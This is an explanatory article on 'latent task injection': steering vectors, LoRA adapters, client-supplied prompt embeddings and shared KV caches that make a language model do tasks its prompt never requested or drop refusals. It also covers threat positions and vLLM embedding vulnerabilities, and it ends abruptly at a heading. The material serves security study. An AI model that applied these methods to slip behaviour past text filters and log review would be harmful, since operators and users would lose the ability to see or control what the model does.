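# Latent task injection: attacks on language models through activations, adapters and cached states

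## What besides the prompt can tell a language model what to do?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, adds one fragment and repeats this until the answer is complete. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The people who run these models guard them mainly through text. Filters scan what users type and what the model writes, and training makes the model likely to decline certain requests.

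A language model's answer depends on more than the words in its prompt. The model computes the answer through millions of intermediate numbers, using weights, the values fixed by training. Anyone who can change those numbers or add to the weights can change the answer without changing the user's prompt. *Latent task injection* means placing something in a model's internal states or added weights that makes it do a task its visible prompt does not request. The phrase is a descriptive label, and the studies use narrower names. Work on activations uses the term steering attacks. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "KV cache hijacking", and *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent attacks". Each name refers to a particular place in the model's computation, so the computation needs explaining first.

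### One request, step by step

When a user types "Name the capital of France:", a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt might become six tokens, counting the colon. The model then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a table that has one vector for every token in its vocabulary. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 numbers.

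The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. The model adds each step's output to the vector that went in. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and they call a token's vector at a given layer an *activation*. In early layers, the activation at "France" reflects little besides the word itself, but in later layers it also includes some information from "capital".

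Attention needs a closer look, because the cache comes out of it. At each layer the model multiplies a token's activation by three weight matrices and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for the information that would be useful at this position, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. Vaswani and colleagues give the formula as

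Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, stacked as rows, and dₖ is the length of a key. Attention multiplies a query by each key to get a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the scores by the square root of dₖ to keep them from growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. A transformer runs several such calculations side by side in every layer.

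After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the colon by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks a token, presumably "Paris".

"Paris" now joins the text as token 7 and the process repeats. This time only the new token needs a query, and Zhang and colleagues write the calculation as

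Attention = softmax(q₇K₁₋₇ᵀ / √dₖ) V₁₋₇

with the general position T where the example has 7. The model computes the query, key and value of "Paris" on the spot. Rows 1 to 6 of K and V, which belong to the user's request, come from the *KV cache*, the store of keys and values from earlier tokens. The cache therefore supplies all of K and V except the last row of each. With a prompt of several thousand tokens, that is nearly everything the new token draws on. Without a cache the model would have to compute the keys and values of the whole text again at every step, and the total work would grow with the square of the text's length.

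Storing the rows works because a token in these models attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so later tokens cannot change its keys and values. Earlier tokens do affect them from the second layer up, where the model computes them from an activation that already contains information from the preceding words. "France" therefore has different keys and values after "Name the capital of" than after "Last summer we drove through". *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan, 2025) describes the cache as the model's memory of the preceding context. The cache stores that context as numbers, and a reader cannot tell from the accompanying text whether the numbers were computed from it.

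### Where a vector, an adapter or a stored cache comes in

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) classify the usual ways of adapting a model by what each one changes. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations while the model runs. Loading a cache from storage is a further case, since it replaces part of the run with a saved result. An attacker's access to each of these depends on who runs the model.

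A *steering vector* enters at the activations, often in the residual stream. During the run, software adds a vector to the activation at some layer:

a ← a + αu

Here a is the activation, u the vector, and α a number that sets the strength. In the France example, the tokens and weights stay the same, and the later layers compute from the shifted activation. The method relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space, so that shifting the activation in a particular direction makes, for example, a cheerful tone or an answer in French more likely. Ostermann and colleagues' argument requires this to hold only approximately, and often enough for the shift to have a predictable effect. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector can be added in many contexts, but that its effect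 depends on the activation it is added to and on everything the network computes afterwards. Hendel, Geva and Globerson found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) that an activation can also carry a whole small task, such as naming a country's capital.

An *adapter* enters through the weights. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Where the original layer turns an input x into W₀x, the adapted layer produces

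W₀x + BAx

The original matrix W₀ stays frozen. B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀ but takes far fewer numbers to specify. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, so a square weight matrix of that width has about 151 million entries. A rank-4 adapter can specify a change to the whole matrix with about 98,000 numbers. Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter file for GPT-3 to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

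In the France example, such an adapter acts on every token in every layer it covers. Hu and colleagues applied theirs to the matrices inside attention. An operator can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another within moments, or permanently add BA to W₀. After that addition, there is a single set of weights, and nothing in the running model distinguishes the adapter's contribution from the original weights.

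Steering vectors and adapters are closer relatives than they look. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit both into one equation for a layer that takes an activation h and returns the next one:

next h = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

W is the layer's weight matrix, b is a constant that the layer adds to every result, and the two m's set the strength of each change. An adapter supplies ΔW, and a steering vector supplies Δb. The difference matters for security because ΔW multiplies h, so its effect varies with the input, and an adapter can hold behaviour that appears on only a few prompts. Δb is the same for every input, although later layers may respond to it more strongly in some contexts than in others.

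A stored cache supplies K and V, which serving software traditionally kept in graphics processor memory for the length of one request. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that moves them to ordinary memory, local disk or remote storage and loads them back when a later request can use them. According to *Building py-kvcache* (2026), the disk version writes its cache files to one directory and files them under a hash, a short fingerprint, of the model's parameters and the text they belong to. The hash identifies the text that should have produced the cached numbers, but it is not computed from the numbers themselves.

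Hosted services also store cached states internally. According to OpenAI's documentation, its prompt cache stores key and value tensors rather than the tokens themselves, possibly encrypted on storage local to the processor, and keeps them for at least 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes cached representations that stay in memory for five minutes by default, or for an hour at extra cost. On Microsoft's Azure, extended caching moves the tensors to local storage when memory is full and keeps them for up to 24 hours.

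The six-token request about France would be too short for OpenAI's cache, which starts at 1,024 tokens on those newer models, but a real application would put it after several pages of instructions. The service then loads the saved keys and values for those pages, and the model processes only what follows. OpenAI reuses a saved state only when all the text up to that point is identical, so the loaded keys and values normally match what the model would have computed, apart from rounding. But the attention formula doesn't check K and V against the words, so the model would continue from the stored numbers even if they came from somewhere else.

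### How prompt injection differs

In prompt injection, the better-known attack, the hostile instruction is text that the model reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and someone has hidden a line in the page telling assistants to close with a poem about the sea. The assistant adds the poem. A filter may miss the hidden line, but anyone who checks the log afterwards can point to it. In latent task injection, the page contains only text about tomatoes, and a shifted activation, an adapter or a cache causes the assistant to add the poem. A complete record of the text would show an innocent request followed by an odd answer.

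Attackers may still use hostile text at an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues first ran their system on hostile text to learn how its internal states changed, then produced similar failures on clean prompts without using that text again. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who can only send ordinary requests to a shared service, and whose text affects a cache that the service later reuses for somebody else. In both studies, the affected run contains no hostile text. In the second study, a filter might still catch something in the attacker's own requests, but it would find nothing in the victim's prompt.

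### Three outcomes that success rates can blur

An attack on internal states can have quite different results, and papers may count any of them as a success.

The model may carry out a task that the attacker chose instead of the one in the prompt. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a memo about office parking and receive a competent Spanish translation of the memo.

An attack can also weaken a safeguard. For example, developers might train a homework tutor to give hints and withhold final answers. If a hidden change removes that refusal, the tutor will give the answer to exercise 4 to a pupil who asks for it. This falls outside the strict definition of latent task injection because the visible prompt requested the task. Such attacks are still relevant because they use the same routes and a filter that inspects only text has the same difficulty identifying how they work.

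An attack may also corrupt the model's output without giving the attacker control over it. For example, when asked about the parking memo, the model returns "parking parking the the 40 40" until it reaches its length limit.

Corruption is the easiest of these effects to mistake for a more impressive one, because stronger interventions tend to produce it. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes on two open models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the model's leaning towards the target concept separately from its ability to give a coherent, relevant reply. The leaning at first grew roughly in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Coherence was highest with almost no intervention and fell as the strength increased in either direction. Ganesh and colleagues had the same problem when they overwrote parts of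 a cache. In some runs the text moved to the topic they had chosen, and in others it stayed on the old topic and became repetitive.

The meaning of a high attack success rate depends on how a study counts successes. Zhang and colleagues measure two rates in their question-answering tests. The untargeted rate counts every wrong answer, while the targeted rate counts only the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. A damaged cache that confuses the model could raise the untargeted rate without raising the targeted rate.

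Wang and colleagues use a measure that falls in between. They record how far accuracy drops on problems that the undisturbed system solved, and they check that the outputs remain valid attempts at the task, which rules out plain gibberish. They also compare their vectors with random ones to separate a structured effect from general damage. A well-formed but wrong answer to an arithmetic problem still counts as corruption under the division above unless the attacker chose that answer. Their study does not cover jailbreaks or the misuse of tools. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), one of the attacks on cooperating models drew the system towards an explicit wrong answer more clearly than it lowered overall accuracy, so the accuracy figures alone would have understated the attacker's control.

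## Can a task be moved into a model without words?

An attacker who wants a model to do a chosen task, and not just to spoil its answer, must insert numbers that encode the task. The evidence that this is possible comes from interpretability research, in which people read and change a model's internal states to find out how it works. These researchers were not attacking the models, and most of them wanted to explain how a model picks up a task from examples. They used open-weight models and had full access to every activation.

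A language model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will probably answer "Yellow", although nobody has asked it to name colours and its weights have not changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Hendel and colleagues suspected that the model compresses the examples into one activation partway through its layers, then uses that activation to produce its answer.

### One activation in place of the examples

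To test the idea, they gave a model the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. The dummy kept the answer to the real question out of the saved numbers. They then started a new run on the bare prompt "Corn →" and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. From that layer on, the model had the word "Corn" and the saved vector to work with, but no examples. If it still answered "Yellow", the vector must have carried the task. They named such an activation a *task vector*. (The name has an older use, for the difference between two models' weights, which always appears below as "weight-space task vector".)

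The experiment tested seven models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word or naming a country's capital. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached 10 to 20%. On the capitals task, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 17% with neither, 84% with the vector and 86% with examples.

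Those averages include some poor results. When asked to name the previous letter, the same model scored 34% with the vector and 50% with examples. The smallest model's score on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 76% to 26% when a vector replaced the examples.

### A prompt that shows one task and a vector that carries another

A bare prompt like "Corn →" gives the model almost no sign of what to do, so the inserted vector has little to override. In latent task injection, the inserted state has to override the user's request. Hendel and colleagues tested something close to this in a further experiment on three pairs of tasks, where they left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another.

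| Task shown by the prompt's examples | Task carried by the vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, without the vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present tense to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

In the third row, the prompt was full of pairs like "go → went", which would normally lead the model to put the next verb in the past tense. After the insertion, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the examples had little effect on the output. This matters more for security than the 80 to 90% figure, because anyone reading the prompt would have predicted the wrong task.

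The middle row is weaker evidence than the other two. Without examples or a vector, the three LLaMA models already returned the first item of a list between 77% and 96% of the time. Overwriting the activation may therefore have only erased the visible task, after which the model returned the first item by default. The other two rows are not open to this explanation, because the LLaMA models almost never produced capitals or "-ing" forms under the same conditions.

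Three pairs of one-word tasks are a small sample. The prompts conveyed their tasks through examples alone, whereas an ordinary user makes a request in words, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions. The results therefore don't show how well a vector would work against a request such as "Please summarise this memo".

### Function vectors

At almost the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry the task. The parts they tested were attention heads, the parallel calculations within each attention step. The researchers gave a model examples with shuffled answers, which show no task, and then set one head at a time to its average output on proper examples. If the right answer became more likely, that head was probably carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, an open model from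 2021, they kept the ten most influential of 448 heads. The *function vector* for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

vₜ = Σ āₜ

Here āₜ is one selected head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate the task, and the sum runs over the selected heads.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes task vectors and function vectors as alternative accounts of the same phenomenon. A task vector is the whole activation at one token, including anything unrelated to the task, whereas a function vector includes only the output of heads shown to affect the task. Hendel and colleagues replaced an activation with the task vector, while Todd and colleagues added the function vector to an activation, as with a steering vector.

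Selecting heads made a large difference. On queries without examples from six tasks, GPT-J scored 5.5% unaided, 9.5% when the researchers added its average activation, and 57.5% with the function vector. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 8.2% unaided to 83.8% with the function vector. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

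Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave the opposite of the word, but with the antonym vector it did so 68% of the time. The examples behind the English-to-French vector translated only single words, yet the vector sometimes led GPT-J to write the rest of the sentence in French. Todd and colleagues warned that a bad actor might use this kind of knowledge to inject functions that cause undesirable behaviour.

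Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, that written instructions produce function vectors too. They took vectors from prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city" and added them while the models processed prompts without instructions. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and examples relied on mostly different heads. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, only four of the 20 most influential heads for each were the same. The conflict test, in which a vector overrode examples, is therefore a poor guide to whether a vector would override a written request.

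*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more overlap, with a group of attention heads playing similar roles across differently worded prompts. Its experiments copy those heads' activations from one prompt into another, in models as large as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### The model has to know the task already

A function vector seems to select an ability the model already has rather than teach it a new one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks, each in eight wordings, on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A vector taken from one wording usually worked on the others. For the most successful tasks, changing the wording lowered the Llama base model's score by less than ten percentage points. Success correlated strongly with how well the model did without the vector (0.72 to 0.87 across the six models). The vector for naming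 a broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", reached 90% in one model and 9% in another. The reported scores are the best over many strengths and layers, so they are near the top of what the method can do.

An experiment on much smaller networks suggests a reason. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, where each symbol depends only on the one before. When the set was small, the network memorised all the processes. It then formed an internal representation of the process that had produced the current sequence and used this to adjust its later layers, much as a task vector would. When the set was large, the network instead searched the sequence for earlier appearances of the current symbol and predicted from what had followed them. This method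 works on unfamiliar processes, but the network has to infer the rule from the context each time and doesn't need a compact vector. If large models work in a similar way, vectors will carry familiar tasks better than new ones. The analogy is loose, though, since the paper also shows that some versions of the first method can generalise.

Inspecting a vector does not reliably reveal its task. One way to inspect it is to apply the model's last step to the vector and see which words score highest. Hendel and colleagues obtained "English" and "translate" from a French-to-English vector in one LLaMA model, but mostly common words like "in" and "the" from a Pythia model. Todd and colleagues got nonsense from their English-to-French vector. Nadaf found incoherent words even for vectors that led the model to the right answer more than 90% of the time.

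### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and they said that harder tasks might need more than one vector. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found that some simple tasks need more than one too. In one task, a model had to answer 1 for strings longer than five characters and 0 for the rest. A single example cannot convey this rule, because "aab → 0" fits many other rules. LLaMA-7B scored 78% with examples and 57% with a task vector (guessing would give 50%). When the researchers instead copied the activations at every example's answer into a prompt whose own answers were random, accuracy rose to 66%. The rule was apparently spread over all the examples. The evidence from their other tasks is weaker. When the rule was whether a digit was at least five, a task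 vector averaged over many prompts did slightly better than activations copied from every example, at 62% against 60%. All their results come from one model.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the failures occur because a task vector acts like one example blended from all the others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives a compatible account, describing a function vector as roughly a weighted sum of small signals from each example, with clear examples weighted more heavily than ambiguous ones.

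Dong and colleagues showed exactly how a single example limits what a simplified transformer can learn. They treat the task as a matrix W that turns an input x into an output y. One example can supply only a matrix of the form W = uvᵀ, and since Wx = u(v·x), every output points along the same direction u. A task that runs both ways, such as swapping the case of a letter, needs both Wx = y and Wy = x. Both vectors must then lie along u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = c²x, so c can only be 1 or −1. The one-example matrix can therefore copy its input or flip its sign, but it cannot swap two unrelated vectors.

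LLaMA-7B behaved largely as this predicts. A task vector changed lower case to upper case with 91% accuracy, and another did the reverse with 99%. On prompts that mixed the two directions, accuracy was 100% with examples but 55% with the vector, because the model produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. The two exceptions that the mathematics allows also appeared. A vector for copying scored 98%, and one for antonyms, which are roughly reversals, scored 73%, compared with 83% with examples. Real transformers are more complicated than the one in the proof, so the explanation's credibility depends on this match with LLaMA.

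### Longer tasks and newer models

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied when these representations form. They used Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and confirmed the main results on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion. A simple classifier could identify the current task from the activations at almost any formatting token in the prompt, but copying those activations into a bare prompt usually had no effect. Only the activation at the token just before the answer reliably transferred the task.

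Task vectors worked on 12 of the team's 14 simple tasks. On the other two, which involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list, the vector reached less than half the accuracy that 32 examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results.

They also asked for longer answers. Some vectors kept working for several words, particularly when the task applied to a list as a whole, while others lost their effect after the first word. The vectors failed most clearly when the examples called for a different operation on each word, such as an antonym for the first and something else for the second. In those cases, the vector carried only the first operation. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas between answers, but copying the activations there did not restore the full sequence either.

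Adding vectors together to build larger tasks has had mixed success. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country. This worked 60% of the time in GPT-J, compared with 32% when the model was given ten ordinary examples. The same method worked only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with examples. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that sums of vectors can also approximate the vector for a more complex task in models that handle images as well as text. All of these combinations are short, and their parts are tasks the model had already seen in examples.

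The most demanding comparison is Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*. They tested older vectors on four recent models alongside a method of their own, which starts from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head:

u = wu′ + b

Here u is the head's output with examples in the prompt, and u′ is its output with the examples hidden. The number w is the share of attention that still goes to the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head retrieves from the examples. A function vector only adds a fixed amount, whereas w also rescales u′, so the effect varies with the input, as an adapter's does. Xiong and colleagues average w and b over many prompts and apply them across every layer, to the tokens of the prompt and of the answer. They call the result a *task operator*. These are their accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

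| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to upper case | 0% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| MATH500 (harder maths problems) | 19% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 61% |

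The single vectors do well on converting text to upper case and poorly on reversing a sequence, where each part of the answer depends on a different part of the input. The function vector scored 57% on removing duplicates in one model, but that was an exception, and it scored only 2% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The operator recovers most of the lost accuracy. When the researchers limited it to the fixed wording of the prompt in a smaller Qwen model, its score on reversing fell from 39% to 8%.

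In both mathematics rows, the prompt contains the problem and an instruction to think step by step. The operator helps the model with a task the user has visibly requested rather than giving it another one, so these rows don't show that someone can insert multi-step reasoning. The same caution applies to *CoT Vectors* (2025), which extends task vectors to step-by-step reasoning. It found that performance varied between layers, and it suggests that one vector per task may not capture the variety of problems within the task.

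Suppose an assistant has been asked to summarise a parking memo, and someone wants it to pick out the dates instead, check each one against a calendar and write to the organiser about any clash. The published evidence makes it plausible that an inserted vector could switch the model to a short, familiar operation, such as listing the dates, but gives little support for the remaining steps. In the closest test, Li and colleagues used a sequence of different operations, and the vector transferred only the first, even though the operations were single words and no instruction in the prompt conflicted with them. Task operators transfer more, but they require control over every layer for as long as the model is writing. Someone with that much control could usually add a sentence to the prompt instead.

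## Who can change a model's internal states, and can text alone do it?

The researchers who moved tasks between prompts could read and overwrite every activation, but few attackers start with that much control. Most people use a language model through a provider's service and mainly send it text. Others run an open-weight model on their own machines and can change anything in it. There are several levels of access between these two, and each level puts different people at risk.

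| Who | What they can change | Likely victim |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of downloaded weights | Weights, activations and cache of their own copy | No user of the model, unless the owner offers the copy to others; possibly outsiders, through what the owner does with the output |
| Publisher of an adapter or steering vector | A file that other people load into their models | Whoever loads the file, and their users |
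| Customer who sends only text | Only the states that the model computes from that text | The provider, if the text gets past the safeguards |
| Customer who may also send embeddings or adapters | Input vectors or added weights, normally for their own requests | The provider; also the customer's own users, if the adapter came from a stranger |
| Another tenant (a customer on the same server) | Stored data that the server shares between customers | The other tenants |
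| Someone inside the serving infrastructure | Weights, activations and caches of the running model | Every customer of the service |

People who remove the safeguards from their own copy of a model have not attacked anybody's system. Suppose a pupil downloads the weights of the homework tutor and steers it until it stops refusing to give final answers. The pupil wanted this change, and any harm comes from what they do with the answers. That harm could be serious if the subject were more dangerous than homework, but passwords and encryption on a server cannot prevent it, because the pupil controls the machine. The pupil also gains nothing by keeping the prompt free of suspicious text, since nobody else will read it.

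The situation is different if a stranger publishes an altered adapter for the tutor and a school installs it, because the school and its pupils then depend on behaviour that the stranger chose. The clean prompt helps the stranger, since a teacher who checks the logs will find only ordinary questions. The same is true of a published steering vector, or of tampered example data from which the school computes its own vector. An experiment in which steering removes refusals from an open-weight model matches the pupil's position, and it applies to the school only if the attacker can also get the vector into the school's system.

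The last two positions in the table depend on how the operator runs the server. Many operators use vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and its documentation describes several of the risks. According to vLLM's *Security*, customers can give an image their own identifier so that the server can recognise it later without examining it again. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, the server discards the later image and answers from the earlier one. Leaving out the identifier avoids this. Shared KV caches can also connect customers who never deal with each other.

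Someone inside the infrastructure can do much more. By default, vLLM sends KV caches between machines unencrypted, and according to its guide, operators should keep those machines on an isolated network. The server's function for replacing the model's weights also works without the key that protects ordinary requests, so an outsider who could reach it might change the model for every customer. The guide therefore recommends placing the server behind a proxy that accepts only the kinds of request the operator has approved.

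### What hosted services accept besides text

Several hosted services run adapters that their customers supply. Together AI lets customers upload a LoRA adapter from storage or import one from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, even if they didn't train it on Together's platform. It also accepts complete fine-tuned models. Fireworks deploys imported adapters on machines reserved for the customer, and for some base models it offers a pay-per-token service without a reserved machine. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* describes a free trial version that allows 100 adapters per account, each under 300 megabytes and with a rank of at most 32.

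A customer of these services normally applies an adapter only to their own requests, so it doesn't give them control of other people's models. But the customer may not have made the adapter. Cloudflare's page points readers to a collection of ready-made adapters on Hugging Face. If one of those contained hidden behaviour, the customer would bring it into the hosted service, and the customer's users would receive the altered answers.

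Some serving software also lets clients directly send *prompt embeddings*, the vectors that a model normally looks up for its tokens before the first layer. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* notes that a model can process vectors that match no token in its vocabulary. Clients can place these vectors in any message of a conversation, next to ordinary text. The operator has to enable the feature, and the documentation warns against doing so for untrusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server.

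NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same option for the company's NIM server, where the operator must also enable it. For its Dynamo software, NVIDIA presents the feature as a privacy measure, since a client can turn sensitive text into vectors before sending it to the server. This also weakens security, because a server filter that scans the words of a request can't check a prompt sent as vectors.

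Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much more control vectors give than words. The experiments changed the vectors of a few tokens just after the lookup and tried to make the model continue with an exact string of random tokens. The length of string that an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of tokens under the attacker's control:

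t = κa

Here a is the number of controlled input tokens, t is the continuation length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and κ is a constant for each model. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, κ was 24.2 for vectors, so controlling one token's vector was enough to dictate about 24 tokens of output. When Fort replaced tokens instead, κ was only 0.12, so dictating one token of output took about eight tokens of input.

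Most of this gap arises because a vector can hold more information than a token. Each vector in that model has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 supplies fewer than 16 bits. Vectors would therefore be expected to give about 500 times as much control, but the measured ratio was about 200. The attacker needed about 22 bits of vector input to fix one bit of output, compared with about 8 bits of text, perhaps because the model was trained on real tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

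These figures come from older models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Making a model recite a fixed string is also different from making it perform a task on new input. The simple search for replacement tokens may have missed better choices. Even so, the results suggest that an operator who accepts embeddings gives clients far more control than one who accepts only text.

Fort acknowledges that most commercial models take only tokens, but names two exceptions. Some models that handle images convert a picture into vectors and insert them among the text's vectors. Some retrieval systems, which fetch documents for the model to use, also insert the documents as vectors, so whoever controls the retrieval directly controls part of the model's input. A customer who uploads a picture has less freedom than a client who sends embeddings, because the customer chooses only the pixels and the service's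 software computes the vectors.

### The prompt-embedding flaw in vLLM

A serious flaw in vLLM's support for prompt embeddings was disclosed in November 2025. Clients sent embeddings as tensors (arrays of numbers), which the server loaded without adequate checks. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the affected versions as 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1.

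The problem came from sparse tensors, which list only the non-zero numbers and their positions. To expand one, the server writes each number at its stated position. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for this, had stopped checking the positions by default in version 2.8.0. A malformed tensor could therefore make the server write outside the memory reserved for the data, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it.

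This was a memory-safety flaw, not latent task injection, because the damage happened while the server was unpacking the tensor, before the model had computed anything from it. An attacker who managed to run code would gain an insider's access to weights and caches, but through an ordinary break-in. The case still confirms that some servers accept tensors from clients, and tensors need safety checks that text does not.

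The repair took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 closed the original report, but OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, called that fix insufficient because it only turned prompt embeddings off by default. An attacker could still crash a server whose operator had turned them back on. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) lists this remaining problem as affecting versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0.

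In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) reported a way around a later version of the check. When the server processed several embeddings at once, they could interfere with a shared setting and let an invalid tensor pass the check. Version 0.26.0 fixes this. The current guide also describes a two-gigabyte memory limit for each embedding, because a sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. The change of default still protects most operators, because these attacks need a server with the feature switched on.

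### The argument that no prompt can reproduce a steered state

A customer who sends only text cannot add a vector to an activation, but could still reach the resulting state if some prompt produced it. If such a prompt always existed, any steering attack on an open-weight model would imply a matching attack through text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost certainly no such prompt exists. "Non-surjective" means here that the mapping from prompts to activations does not reach every possible activation.

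Their argument starts from the fact that the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous, because a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The numbers in an activation can vary continuously, so the activations that prompts produce are separate points with gaps between them. Suppose a model has only three possible prompts, whose activations are the single numbers 0.3, 1.7 and 2.4. Adding 0.5 to the first gives 0.8, which no prompt produces. But adding 1.4 gives 1.7, which is the second prompt's activation, so the argument has to rule out such coincidences.

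For this Mishra and colleagues rely on a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, which says that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The proof treats an activation as a function of the model's weights, Θ. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice has no chance of hitting it. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the activations r of two prompts, s and s′:

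h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights for which the distance between two different prompts' activations is not zero. It follows that the two activations can coincide only for an extremely thin set of weights. Training begins from random weights, which almost surely lie outside that set, and the paper proves that the weights stay outside it after any finite number of ordinary training steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activation. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which activations coincide, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

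Mishra and colleagues then add a steering vector v to the distance:

g(Θ, v) = ‖r(s′; Θ) − (r̃(s; Θ) + v)‖²

Here r̃ is the activation in the steered run just before the software adds v. When v is zero, g equals h, which is not zero everywhere. So g is not zero everywhere, and adding a randomly chosen vector almost surely moves the activation to a point that no prompt reaches.

In practice, researchers compute steering vectors rather than choosing them at random, often by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another. Such a vector is a smooth function of the weights, so the same kind of proof applies, but it needs extra conditions. Each set must contain at least two prompts, some of the prompts must differ in length, and no position may have the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues call these conditions realistic, but the last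 one is doubtful for chat models because chat software usually wraps every prompt in the same formatting tokens. This may not affect the conclusion, since tokens that appear in both sets would tend to cancel in the subtraction.

The remaining case is a vector, like the 1.4 in the example, that someone has chosen to reproduce another prompt's activation exactly. The activations can match at one token, but the proof shows that the two runs almost surely differ at the next. A prompt could reproduce the whole steered run only if the activations happened to match again at every token.

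### Tests on three models

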